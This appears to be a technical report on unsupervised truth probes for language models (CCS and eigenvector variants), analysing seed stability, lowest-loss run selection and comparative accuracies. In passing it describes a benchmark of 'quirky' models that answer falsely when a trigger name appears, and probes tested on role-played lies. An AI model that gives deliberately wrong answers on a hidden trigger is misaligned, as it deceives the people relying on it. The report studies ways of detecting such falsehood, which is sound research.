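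Part of the angle between two runs' directions may be left over from their random starts. Under a single prompt, at least 2,896 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions show no variation in the training data, so the gradient has no component there. A random starting vector of length 1 has a component of length 0.84 in that space, which weight decay at the original settings shrinks to about 0.76. If two runs learn the same vector in the remaining dimensions but keep different random components, their cosine is about 0.63 when the learned vector has length 1 and 0.87 when it has length 2, even though they give identical outputs on every training pair. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so it would preserve the random component only approximately.

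Fry and colleagues also covered harder data, comparing directions with those of 20 CCS probes on five datasets (IMDB, Amazon, BoolQ, RTE and the news topics of AG News) with UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The average cosine between CCS probes was 0.78. They appear to have used absolute values of the cosines, since all 20 of their averages for random vectors are positive and close to 0.02. The next table also gives accuracies in per cent.

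| Activations | Mean cosine between CCS probes | CCS | Untrained probes | Labelled probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 0.84 | 68.6 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 0.88 | 83.1 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 0.86 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.53 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 0.78 | 71.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

The cosine tended to be higher where CCS was more accurate, which the averages don't show. In the nine combinations of activations and dataset where CCS was more than 70% accurate, the mean cosine was 0.95 and the lowest was 0.84. In the other eleven, the mean was 0.64. Accuracy with GPT-Neo did not exceed 63% on any dataset, which accounts for its low average cosine.

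This largely reconciles the three studies. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* selected datasets that the model solves, where seeds tend to agree. Schouten and Bloem's accuracies also hardly vary on their easy datasets. The average of 0.78 is lower because it includes data on which CCS fails. This explanation also fits an early suggestion by Burns and colleagues that the CCS direction may be "relatively easy to find". They found that CCS sometimes works well even with a single training pair, although their one-pair results varied a lot between datasets.

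However, probes trained from different seeds can be very similar and still be inaccurate. On RTE with the UnifiedQA encoder, the CCS probes had a mean cosine of 0.97, one of the highest in the study, but an accuracy of only 52%. The runs found nearly the same direction, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Judging by the cosines alone, someone without labels would trust this probe more than the one for Amazon reviews on the decoder, which had a mean cosine of 0.84 and an accuracy of 94%.

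### What untrained probes achieve

Comparing a probe's accuracy before and after training shows how much training contributes. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that untrained probes average 75% on some easy datasets. CCS benefits from the best-sign rule just as untrained probes do, so 75% is a fairer baseline than 50% on those datasets.

One of the method's originators accepted the baseline in a reply to the post, but disagreed about what it implied. He considered going from 75% to 95% accuracy a large improvement because it cuts the number of errors to a fifth. He also doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, because UnifiedQA's training on question answering should make truth unusually prominent.

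The results of Fry and colleagues partly support him. Their untrained probes averaged 63.9%, well below 75%. But high scores aren't limited to UnifiedQA. Untrained probes also reached 81% on both sets of reviews with DeBERTa, which has had no such training. With GPT-Neo they averaged only 56.0%, compared with the roughly 52% that random guessing would average on 400 questions if the better sign were chosen afterward.

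CCS averaged 71.1%, about 7 points more than the untrained probes. On GPT-Neo, CCS scored 55.1%, which was 0.9 points lower than the untrained probes. That difference is too small to mean much with 2,000 test questions in total, but the comparison favoured CCS, because its accuracies come from the lowest-loss run of ten, while the untrained figures are averages over ten random vectors.

Untrained probes did better than CCS in eight of the 20 combinations. The largest gap was on AG News with DeBERTa, where the untrained probes averaged 65% and CCS scored 50%. A labelled probe reached 94% there, so the information was available. The CCS probes had a mean cosine of 0.70, far above chance, so training seems to have drawn them towards a shared direction that carries little information about the topic. A rival feature would have this effect, although Fry and colleagues didn't check what the direction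 encoded.

An untrained baseline helps to interpret a middling score. A score of 65% may reflect a weak truth signal, or training may not have improved on the starting vector. Schouten and Bloem report no untrained baseline, so their better RTE runs, at 61% and 68%, are hard to judge.

### Evidence from newer models

These measurements come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and later studies seldom isolate the effect of the seed. *Truth is Universal* (2024) trained CCS 20 times on activations from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and tested it on topics absent from the training data. CCS scored 84.8 ± 6.4%, compared with 94.6 ± 0.7% for a logistic regression trained with labels. Each run also drew a new random sample of training data, so the 6.4 points reflect both the seed and the sample. The same resampling barely affected the logistic regression, which suggests that the data alone aren't very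 noisy, but CCS may be more sensitive to the sample.

The study also applied the probes to lies told in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Over 100 runs, CCS scored 73 ± 12%. Logistic regression also varied a lot here, at 79 ± 8%, so much of the instability probably comes from applying a probe to text unlike its training data.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports CCS baselines of 67.0 ± 0.001 on GSM8K maths problems and 63.0 ± 0.001 on TruthfulQA. These are maxima over both signs and all layers, and the table doesn't define the ± figures, so their small size isn't evidence that single runs are stable.

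*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) is the most extensive recent application of CCS. It tests whether probes separate harmful statements from safe ones, training them on every layer of 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Sadiekh et al. describe the work as an analysis of the stability of CCS, but they mean stability under negation and rephrasing. They run CCS ten times for 1,500 epochs and average the results, without selecting a run by its loss. The intervals they plot show variation across layers, and they report no spread between the ten runs. Averaging represents ordinary runs better than selection does, but on a dataset like ent_bank an average of 82% would hide both the good runs and the failures.

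Sadiekh and colleagues don't mention aligning the signs of the runs before averaging. Skipping this step would do little harm if they averaged accuracies after choosing the better sign for each run, but it would distort averaged probabilities.

For probes trained with labels, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares 100 seeds per probe design. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss rather than the median one lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average and by 0.003 in the median design. Changing the design mattered much more. With median seeds, the best design had a test loss of 0.025, compared with 0.064 for a linear probe on averaged activations. These are losses on labelled data, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy spreads of CCS. The validation loss also measures errors against the right answers, which the CCS loss doesn't use.

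## Why the original method keeps the lowest-loss run, and whether that run is the most accurate

When some seeds give a useful probe and others a useless one, the experimenter has to choose a run without knowing the right answers. Keeping the run with the lowest CCS loss works well if bad runs have a higher loss than good ones. It selects the wrong run if a probe can get a lower loss by tracking something other than truth. There is little published evidence on which happens more often.

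### What the original paper says about the rule

Burns and colleagues state the rule of keeping the lowest-loss run in their main text and an appendix, but they don't explain why they chose it or why they used ten runs. They include no ablation of the number of restarts, and they don't report how much the ten losses differed or how often a run failed. They preferred a learning rate that consistently gave low loss, which suggests that some runs at other rates ended with a higher loss, but they give no figures.

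"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" used low loss to choose between the encoder and decoder as well as among random restarts, so its published accuracies depend on low loss being a good guide to accuracy in both choices.

The blog post *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision* explains code taken largely from the original repository. Each run returns its CCS loss from the last training step, and a second function keeps the probe with the lowest loss from a chosen number of runs. This loss is computed on the training pairs, so it doesn't measure how the probe does on new questions. It also leaves out weight decay, because AdamW applies the decay directly to the parameters instead of adding it to the loss. Comparing runs by this loss therefore doesn't penalize a run that lowers its loss just by making θ longer.

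The original method probably keeps the lowest-loss run because training can end in different places, some of them bad, and the loss is the obvious score to use when there are no labels. Burns and colleagues also argue that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to have. If that is correct, a probe with a very low loss has probably found truth. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for an arbitrary feature can have an equally low loss, so the argument depends on which features language models represent, and how strongly.

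### Why the starting point matters

Ordinary logistic regression has a convex loss, so training leads to the same lowest value from every starting point. Supervised probes therefore rarely need restarts.

The sign ambiguity is enough to prove that the CCS loss isn't convex. Suppose every pair has projections of 2 and −2 along θ, and there is no bias. The loss is 0.014 for both θ and −θ, but 0.25 at their midpoint, the zero vector. A convex function's value at the midpoint can't be higher than the average of its values at the two ends, which here is 0.014.

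These two valleys are equally deep, so which one a run reaches affects only the sign. Valleys that belong to different features can have different depths, and the lowest-loss rule is meant to choose the deepest one the restarts reach. Changing the optimizer doesn't remove the valleys. L-BFGS, which Laurito and colleagues use, still moves downhill from its starting point.

### Three cases with ten restarts

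Whether restarts improve accuracy depends on how loss and accuracy are correlated across runs. Calculations for three simple cases, which assume that the runs are independent, show how much this matters.

In the favourable case, 30% of runs fail and every failed run has a higher loss than every good one. Keeping the lowest-loss run of ten then gives a failed run only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

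In the neutral case, 30% of runs fail and loss is unrelated to accuracy. Choosing the run with the lowest loss is then the same as choosing one at random, so the chance of picking a failed run stays at 30% however many runs there are.

In the harmful case, 20% of runs converge to a wrong feature that has a lower loss than truth. The rule selects a wrong run whenever at least one of the ten converges to that feature. The probability of this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

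| Number of runs | Bad run selected: failures have higher loss | Bad run selected: loss unrelated to accuracy | Bad run selected: wrong feature has lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 30% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 30% | 67% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 30% | 89% |
| 20 | Below 0.000001% | 30% | 99% |

Most of the benefit of restarts comes from the first few if the lowest-loss run is also the most accurate. But if the wrong feature has the lowest loss, each extra restart is another chance to find it, so training only once works much better.

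For the ent_bank dataset, Schouten and Bloem report an average accuracy at the full stop that would fit about seven of 30 runs scoring 48% and the rest 93%. If the failed runs had the higher loss, keeping the lowest-loss run of ten would give 93% accuracy almost every time. If they had the lower loss, this would keep a failed run about 93% of the time, and the expected accuracy would fall to about 51%. Schouten and Bloem don't report the losses, so their results fit either possibility.

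An experimenter could also choose a run without labels by grouping the runs by how often their answers agree, after aligning their signs, and keeping one from the largest group. In the harmful case, the wrong runs would outnumber the right ones only 0.6% of the time and tie with them another 2.6% of the time. But this method does worse than the lowest-loss rule in the favourable case. If all the failed runs share the same wrong answers, they outnumber the good runs about 5% of the time, whereas the lowest-loss rule fails six times in a million. Grouping also fails whenever most runs find the wrong feature.

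### Loss depends on scale as well as direction

A perfectly accurate probe can have a high loss, because the length of θ and the bias affect the loss but not the answers. Suppose a probe gives the true text of every pair a probability of 0.54 and the false text 0.46. The two add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero, but the confidence loss is 0.46², or about 0.21. The total is therefore higher than 0.20, the lowest loss a constant probe can have.

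A probe that is right on only 80% of the questions, but always gives one text 0.95 and the other 0.05, has a loss of 0.0025. The lowest-loss rule would select it over the perfect probe, whose loss is much higher. Making the perfect probe's θ about 18 times longer would give it the same loss without changing any of its answers. Adjusting its bias instead would lower the loss only to about 0.17.

Restarts of the same recipe probably don't differ this much in scale, because they all start from a θ of length one and train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. If two of them end with a θ of similar length, the difference in loss mostly reflects how far apart the two texts of each pair lie along θ. Comparing their losses then has some meaning, but it measures how prominent a feature is. When runs use different layers, models or ways of normalizing the activations, the scale can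 differ for reasons unrelated to what the probe has found.

One way to reduce the problem is to rescale the runs before comparing them. The experimenter would multiply each θ by a number that makes the average size of θ·(x+ − x−) the same in every run, refit the bias, and only then compute the loss. Here are two probes after such a rescaling, both without a bias:

| Projections of the two texts | Average size of θ·(x+ − x−) | CCS loss |
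|---|---|---|
| ±2 in every pair | 4 | 0.014 |
| ±3.5 in half of the pairs, ±0.5 in the rest | 4 | 0.072 |

A longer θ can no longer give either probe a lower loss. The first probe has a lower loss because it separates every pair equally clearly. No one has published a test of whether this correction selects more accurate runs.

Burns and colleagues point out that a network could stretch or shrink its activations along some direction without changing its behaviour, as long as later layers compensated. The variance along a direction is therefore somewhat arbitrary. They use this to argue against classifying by the direction of largest variance, but the argument also applies to the CCS loss, because larger projections make a probe more confident.

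Their alternative is a method called bimodal salience search, which looks for a direction along which the displacements form two tight clusters. It splits the projected displacements at zero, adds the variances on the two sides, and divides the sum by the total variance:

L = (variance of the negative projections + variance of the positive projections) / total variance

Multiplying θ by any number leaves this ratio unchanged. The ratio is 0 for the first probe in the table and 0.72 for the second. Burns and colleagues ran this search 20 times from random directions and again kept the run with the lowest loss. This method's mean accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

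The similar accuracy suggests that the scale-dependent loss did not seriously hurt CCS on their data. It is little evidence for or against keeping the lowest-loss run, because they don't compare the selected runs with the others for either method. A scale-free loss also can't exclude a distractor. If half the pairs contain "Banana" and half "Shed", the displacements can form two tight clusters unrelated to truth.

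### High loss and high accuracy on new questions

A probe can be accurate despite a high loss. The clearest evidence is in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, where the loss on held-out pairs was sometimes above 0.20 although accuracy stayed high. The probes had overfitted the training pairs and often rated both texts of a new pair as true, or both as false.

If both outputs are close to 0, the consistency loss is about 1 and the confidence loss about 0, so the pair costs 1. If both are close to 1, each term is about 1 and the pair costs 2. With all other pairs close to perfect, the average loss is therefore roughly

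L ≈ (share of pairs near 0) + 2 · (share of pairs near 1)

It takes only 10% of pairs with both outputs near 1, or 20% with both near 0, to reach 0.20.

The probes still tended to answer such pairs correctly, because they usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. Suppose 10% of pairs have both outputs near 1, another 10% have both near 0, and the remaining 80% are consistent and correct. If the probe gets three quarters of the inconsistent pairs right, its accuracy is 95% and its loss is about 0.30.

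A loss above 0.20 on new questions is therefore no reason to discard a probe, but it means the probe's outputs can't be read as probabilities of truth.

Overfitting also makes the lowest-loss rule less reliable, because the rule uses training loss. If all ten runs fit the training pairs almost perfectly, the choice between them depends on tiny differences in loss. A run with projections of 4 and −4 in every training pair has a loss of 0.0003, and one with projections of 4.5 and −4.5 has a loss of 0.0001. The rule would pick the second, but a difference this small may only mean that its θ is slightly longer.

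One of the method's originators argued in his reply that the questions of interest can always be part of the training set. He added that he and his co-authors had not looked much at loss and that he considers accuracy more important. A commenter answered that a test set is needed exactly because the training and test results differ.

The reply is reasonable when labels are available to measure accuracy at the end, but it doesn't help with choosing between runs, which has to happen without labels. Training on the questions of interest doesn't rule out overfitting either, because if there are few enough questions, a linear probe can fit many wrong sets of answers to them.

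Ranking the runs by their loss on held-out, unlabelled questions would be a simple improvement, and the questions of interest could stay in the training set. Removing weight decay made held-out loss and accuracy worse, while the training loss probably improved because nothing then limited the length of θ. This gives some indirect support for ranking by held-out loss. However, it compares two training settings, and held-out loss might not track accuracy in the same way across restarts within one setting.

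### The encoder and the decoder of UnifiedQA

Burns and colleagues used UnifiedQA's encoder because it generally gave a lower loss than the decoder. Fry and colleagues later tested both the encoder and the decoder with the same model family. They also kept the lowest-loss run of ten, so each CCS accuracy in the table comes from a run selected for its low loss.

| Dataset | CCS, encoder | CCS, decoder | Labelled probe, encoder | Labelled probe, decoder |
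|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 92.0% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 92.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 94.3% |
| BoolQ | 52.3% | 97.8% | 88.8% | 98.5% |
| AG News | 52.8% | 59.2% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| RTE | 51.8% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| Average | 68.6% | 83.1% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

(The decoder's AG News figure may be a copying error, since the same four digits, 0.5924, appear in the paper as the mean cosine between CCS probes for that dataset.)

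On BoolQ, the encoder's probe was barely better than guessing but gave confident outputs. The decoder's probe was almost perfect, with outputs clustered around 0.5. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS outputs shouldn't be interpreted as probabilities.

They don't report the losses, but a histogram of the averaged answer p̃ narrows them down. Write c for 1 − |2p̃ − 1|, which is 1 when p̃ is 0.5 and 0 when p̃ is 0 or 1. A fixed p̃ fixes the difference between p+ and p−, and trying every pair of outputs with that difference shows that the original loss of the pair must satisfy

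0.2c² ≤ L ≤ 2c²

A pair with p̃ at 0.55 therefore has a loss of at least 0.16, and a pair with p̃ at 0.95 has a loss of at most 0.02. Fry and colleagues compare their histograms with Burns and colleagues' histogram of p̃. If theirs show the same quantity, the decoder's accurate probe must have had a much higher loss than the encoder's useless one. Choosing the probe with the lower loss on BoolQ would then have meant choosing the one with 52.3% accuracy over the one with 97.8%.

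This result may not generalize. UnifiedQA's training data included BoolQ, so its decoder may represent those answers unusually well. Without BoolQ, the gap between the averages shrinks from 14.4 points to 6.7, with the encoder at 72.7% and the decoder at 79.4%.

Burns and colleagues also got a different result. Their encoder reached 82.1% and their decoder 81.0%, so choosing by loss made little difference and, if anything, helped slightly. When each prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the model, the encoder stayed at 83.8% while the decoder dropped to 73.5%. The set-ups differ in several ways. Fry and colleagues used the Large version of UnifiedQA, whereas *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* describes the original experiments as using the 11-billion-parameter version. Fry and colleagues also used five datasets instead of ten and normalized the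 activations differently.

The encoder and the decoder produce different activations, so comparing probe losses between them is not the same as comparing restarts on one set of activations. The example shows that a probe with a low loss can give useless answers and one with a high loss can give excellent answers, but it doesn't show how often this happens among ten runs of the same probe.

On BoolQ with the encoder, the selected run scored 52.3%, while untrained probes averaged 60.5%, so keeping the lowest-loss of ten runs didn't prevent a failure. The 20 CCS probes that Fry and colleagues compared on these activations had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, which suggests that most runs converged to a similar direction. If nearly all runs converge to the same wrong direction, no rule for choosing between them can help much.

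### When truth is the weaker contrast

Schouten and Bloem found that sentiment is a stronger contrast than plausibility in COPA. This shows how a wrong feature could have the lowest loss.

Two of their examples show why sentiment satisfies the loss so well. Both pairs have some of the largest projections in the dataset, so typical pairs would look less extreme. The losses in the last column were calculated for this report, using a bias-free probe that points along the sentiment direction.

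| Event | Less pleasant option | More pleasant option | CCS loss for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests | His guests went hungry (3.2) | His guests were gracious (−2.3) | 0.011 |
| A man cut in front of me in the long line | I confronted him (2.3) | I smiled at him (−2.9) | 0.004 |

The plausible option is the pleasant one in the first pair and the unpleasant one in the second. A sentiment probe therefore gets one pair right and the other wrong, but its loss is very low on both.

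In the two-feature model from the discussion of seeds, each run ends up relying on whichever feature contributes more at the start. A probe of length ℓ along a feature of strength s has a loss of σ(−ℓs)², so if all runs end with the same length, those that rely on the stronger feature have the lower loss. Keeping the lowest-loss run would then select the weaker feature only if every run relied on it.

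| Strength of the other feature relative to truth | Chance that one run finds truth | Chance that the best of ten is truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 47% | 0.05% |
| 1.25 | 43% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.0005% |

In this model, the lowest-loss run of ten almost always tracks the more prominent feature, even if its advantage is slight. Restarts therefore make CCS more consistent, but the selected run is almost always wrong when the more prominent feature is something other than truth.

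Real data contain more than two features, and the final lengths of θ will differ somewhat, so the actual probabilities should be less extreme. The accuracies on COPA loosely fit the model. With activations from the answer, the median run scored 55%, close to the sentiment direction's 53%, and the best scored 68%, close to the second direction's 70%. It is unknown whether the best run also had a higher loss than the median run.

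RTE may be a similar case. Schouten and Bloem also classified each dataset's examples by the principal components of its displacements. With activations from the answer, the largest component was 49% accurate on RTE and the second was 68% accurate, while the best of 30 CCS runs was 61% accurate. They didn't investigate what the largest component represents.

### How to test the rule

None of the studies discussed so far reports both loss and accuracy for a set of restarts. Schouten and Bloem give the accuracies of 30 runs without their losses, and Fry and colleagues give only the accuracy of the selected run. Schouten and Bloem also mention *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), in which Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS failed to learn truth in various settings, possibly because it had learned another feature. That is a reason to expect some low-loss runs to fail, but it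 doesn't show how the losses of accurate and inaccurate runs compare on the same data.

The missing test of whether the lowest-loss run is the most accurate would take little compute. For each dataset and layer, the experimenter would train about 100 probes from different seeds and record each probe's training loss, loss on held-out questions, and loss after rescaling. Labels would be used only for evaluation, with one set of labelled questions to fix each probe's sign and a separate set to measure its accuracy. Choosing the better sign on the same questions used to measure accuracy would hide runs that score below 50%.

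The rank correlation between loss and accuracy would then show whether runs with a lower loss tend to be more accurate. It compares only the order of the runs, so it doesn't matter that losses can differ by factors of a hundred. Ten runs are too few, because even a correlation of 0.6 in either direction could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs, anything beyond about 0.2 would be noteworthy.

If the losses and accuracies roughly followed a joint normal distribution, the correlation would translate directly into accuracy. The lowest of ten losses lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected gain over a single run is

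gain ≈ −1.54 · r · (standard deviation of accuracy)

where r is the correlation between loss and accuracy. On snli, where accuracy varied by 14 points with activations from the answer, a correlation of −0.5 would mean a gain of about 11 points and a correlation of +0.5 a loss of about 11 points. Going from ten runs to 20 would raise the factor only from 1.54 to 1.87. When runs either succeed or fail outright, as on ent_bank, the distribution is far from normal and this formula is only a rough guide.

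A correlation over all runs can also miss what happens at the lowest losses, which are the only ones that affect the selection. If 5% of runs find a wrong feature with the lowest loss, and lower loss goes with higher accuracy among the rest, the correlation may look good, but the lowest-loss run of ten would still have the wrong feature 40% of the time. The experiment should therefore also measure the accuracy of the selected run directly. Given 100 trained probes, the experimenter can do this without further training by repeatedly drawing ten at random, picking the one with the lowest loss, and averaging the accuracies of the picks.

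That average should be compared with the median run, which shows what to expect without selection, and with the most accurate run in each draw, which shows the most that any selection rule could achieve. The accuracies from Schouten and Bloem give an idea of how much there is to win or lose, in percentage points:

| Dataset and token | Best run minus median run | Median run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
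| ent_bank, full stop | 1 | 45 |
| snli, answer | 4 | 37 |
| snli, full stop | 8 | 4 |
| COPA, answer | 13 | 4 |
| RTE, answer | 11 | 4 |
| RTE, full stop | 11 | 12 |

On ent_bank and on snli at the answer, the median run is already nearly as good as the best, so a selection rule is useful mainly for avoiding failed runs. On COPA and on RTE at the answer, the median run is poor, and a good rule would have to pick out the few runs that do better. The lowest-loss rule might well avoid failed runs, which may have a high loss, but fail to pick out the better ones, because a run that finds a weaker feature is likely to have a low loss too. Easy datasets such as cities can't be used to test the rule, since every run there has practically the same accuracy.

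## Methods that need no random restarts

Random restarts matter for CCS because its loss has many local minima, and the starting point determines which one a run reaches. Several related methods avoid restarts by replacing the loss with a quadratic function of the probe's direction. Such a function normally has one best direction, apart from the sign, and standard linear algebra can find it.

### Why a quadratic function has one best direction

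Suppose we score a direction w, a unit vector, as wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix computed from the activations. For example, if A is the covariance matrix of the activations, the score is their variance along w.

An eigenvector of A is a vector v that A only stretches, so Av = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. Call them v₁, v₂ and so on, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. Any w of length one is a mixture c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients add up to one. Its score is

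wᵀAw = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't be higher than λ₁. If λ₁ is strictly the largest, only v₁ and −v₁ reach it.

The other eigenvectors are not local maxima. At v₂, for example, turning slightly towards v₁ shifts weight from λ₂ to λ₁ and raises the score. Even gradient training would therefore reach v₁ or −v₁ from almost any starting point.

These methods need the largest eigenvalue. EleutherAI points out that this can differ from the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, because some of the matrices have negative eigenvalues. A strongly negative eigenvalue can belong to a feature that both texts of a pair share, such as the topic of the question. If that eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, simple power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix, would return the shared feature.

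The result is sensitive to small changes in the training data when the two largest eigenvalues are nearly equal. Suppose they are 1 and 0.98, and a slightly different training sample changes the matrix entry that links the two directions from 0 to 0.01. The top eigenvector then turns by 22.5 degrees. If the second eigenvalue were 0.5, the same change would turn it by only about 1 degree. If the two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every mixture of the two directions is equally good, and an algorithm that starts from a random vector may return a different one each time.

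### The top principal component of the displacements

The oldest of these methods, contrastive representation clustering by the top principal component (CRC-TPC), comes from the original CCS paper. Burns and colleagues reasoned that the two texts of a pair are almost identical except that one is true and the other false, so the main difference between their activations should relate to truth. CRC-TPC finds the direction along which the differences x+ − x− vary most, then splits the pairs by whether their projections onto it are above or below zero.

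CRC-TPC averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS. It did 3.6 points better than CCS on RoBERTa and 3.3 points worse on UnifiedQA. Farquhar and colleagues also found that it performed well on Chinchilla, with less variation between seeds than CCS. They take this as a sign that performance comes mostly from contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning rather than from the CCS loss.

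In the experiments by Fry and colleagues, the top component and CCS had similar average scores, 73.1% and 71.1%, but sometimes differed widely on a given model and dataset. On news topics with DeBERTa, the top component scored 82.5% and CCS 50%. On Amazon reviews with the UnifiedQA decoder, the top component scored 76.8% and CCS 94%.

At first sight, CRC-TPC rewards only variance, which has no obvious connection to truth. EleutherAI showed that it also rewards consistency. Let A now stand for the projection of x+ onto w, and B for the projection of x−. The variance of their difference is

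Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is negative if A tends to be high when B is low, as it should be for a statement and its negation. CRC-TPC therefore rewards variance through the first two terms and negation consistency through the last. Here are three features with the same variance:

| Feature | Var(A) | Var(B) | Cov(A, B) | Var(A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite in the two texts | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
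| Unrelated between the two texts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shared by the two texts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weakness is that variance can make up for a lack of consistency. An unrelated feature beats the opposite one when its variance in each text exceeds 2.

### Adding paraphrases and labels

EleutherAI published an extension called VINC-S in 2024. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision, which are the four parts of its score:

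- Variance is Var(A) + Var(B), as in CRC-TPC.
- Paraphrase invariance subtracts the variance of the projections among different wordings of the same statement, since rewording a statement shouldn't change whether it is true.
- Negative covariance is −2Cov(A, B), the consistency part of CRC-TPC.
- Supervision is optional and rewards directions that separate the average true text from the average false text in a labelled set.

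The method computes the variance and covariance parts from the average activation of each statement's paraphrases. The experimenter chooses a weight for each of the four parts. All four parts are quadratic in w, so their weighted sum is too, and the best direction is again an eigenvector. CRC-TPC is the special case where variance and negative covariance have equal weights and the other two parts have zero weight.

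The test used 12 tasks from the Quirky Models benchmark, whose language models answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". EleutherAI trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder ones in Bob's. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over all layers, for one of the two ways of producing paraphrases.

| Method | AUROC |
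|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference between the average true and false texts (uses labels) | 0.630 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

EleutherAI called all the effects small and the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The best settings came from a search over the weights, so selection may explain part of their small lead. The benchmark was also limited because fine-tuning had not exposed the models to activations like those of the contrast pairs.

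Of the individual parts, variance was important, although the team had suspected it would be useless because nothing about truth requires it. Negative covariance hurt performance on average across all layers, even though it had the clearest logical justification. At the layer that EleutherAI would normally choose for probing, most settings worked about equally well as long as they included variance.

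VINC, the version without labels, is nevertheless the default method in *CCS-Lib*. Laurito and colleagues recommend it as a faster-training alternative to CCS.

### Scoring consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem, by contrast, remove the reward for variance. They propose two scores that compare the variance of the displacements with the variance of the activations.

Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts one from the other:

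DRC = Var(A − B) − [Var(A) + Var(B)] = −2Cov(A, B)

Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides instead:

RRC = Var(A − B) / [Var(A) + Var(B)]

The ratio is 2 if the two projections always cancel, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are always equal. Maximizing it is a generalized eigenproblem, which has a second matrix on the right-hand side but can also be solved directly with linear algebra.

A small example shows how these scores can disagree with CRC-TPC. Each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The second is a nuisance feature that varies a lot but is unrelated between the two texts of a pair. The data are already centred.

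| Pair | Right answer | x+ | x− | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | No | (−1, 1) | (1, −3) | (−2, 4) |
| 3 | No | (−1, −1) | (1, 3) | (−2, −4) |
| 4 | Yes | (1, −3) | (−1, −1) | (2, −2) |

The two features are uncorrelated here, so the eigenvectors are simply the two axes.

| Direction | Var(A) + Var(B) | Cov(A, B) | CRC-TPC score | DRC score | RRC score | Accuracy |
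|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Nuisance | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

CRC-TPC picks the nuisance direction and gets half of the answers right, while DRC and RRC both pick truth.

However, DRC still depends on scale, because large projections can have a large covariance even when their correlation is weak. If the nuisance had a correlation of −0.3 between the two texts, its covariance would be −1.5 and its DRC score would be 3, higher than truth's 2. Its RRC score would rise only to 1.3, so truth would still score higher on that ratio.

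When there are few pairs, the ratio may have no unique maximum. By the counting argument for low-loss probes, a linear probe can generally produce any set of centred scores if there are N pairs and at least 2N − 2 dimensions. It can then make the two projections cancel exactly in N − 1 independent directions. These directions all have the maximum ratio of 2, so the top eigenvalue is repeated and the choice among them is arbitrary. The usual remedies are to keep only the leading principal components of the activations or to add a small constant to the denominator, which penalizes directions with little variance.

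DRC also has a geometric interpretation. If a plane through the origin separates truth from falsehood perfectly, reflecting x− across it should give x+. Schouten and Bloem show that minimizing the squared error of this reflection gives exactly the DRC direction.

They had hoped to tell apart two directions that differ if truth is correlated with another feature. One is perpendicular to the plane that best separates true from false texts, and the other is the direction in which an activation has to move to change from true to false. Both eigenproblems give the same answer for the two directions, so neither can tell them apart.

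### Results on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared these methods with their 30 CCS runs per dataset. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the CCS figures are for the median run. The last row was calculated from the rows above it.

| Dataset | Answer: CCS | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC | Full stop: CCS | CRC-TPC | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
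| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| ent_bank | 86 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 93 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| snli | 86 | 77 | 82 | 73 | 85 | 81 | 87 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 47 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
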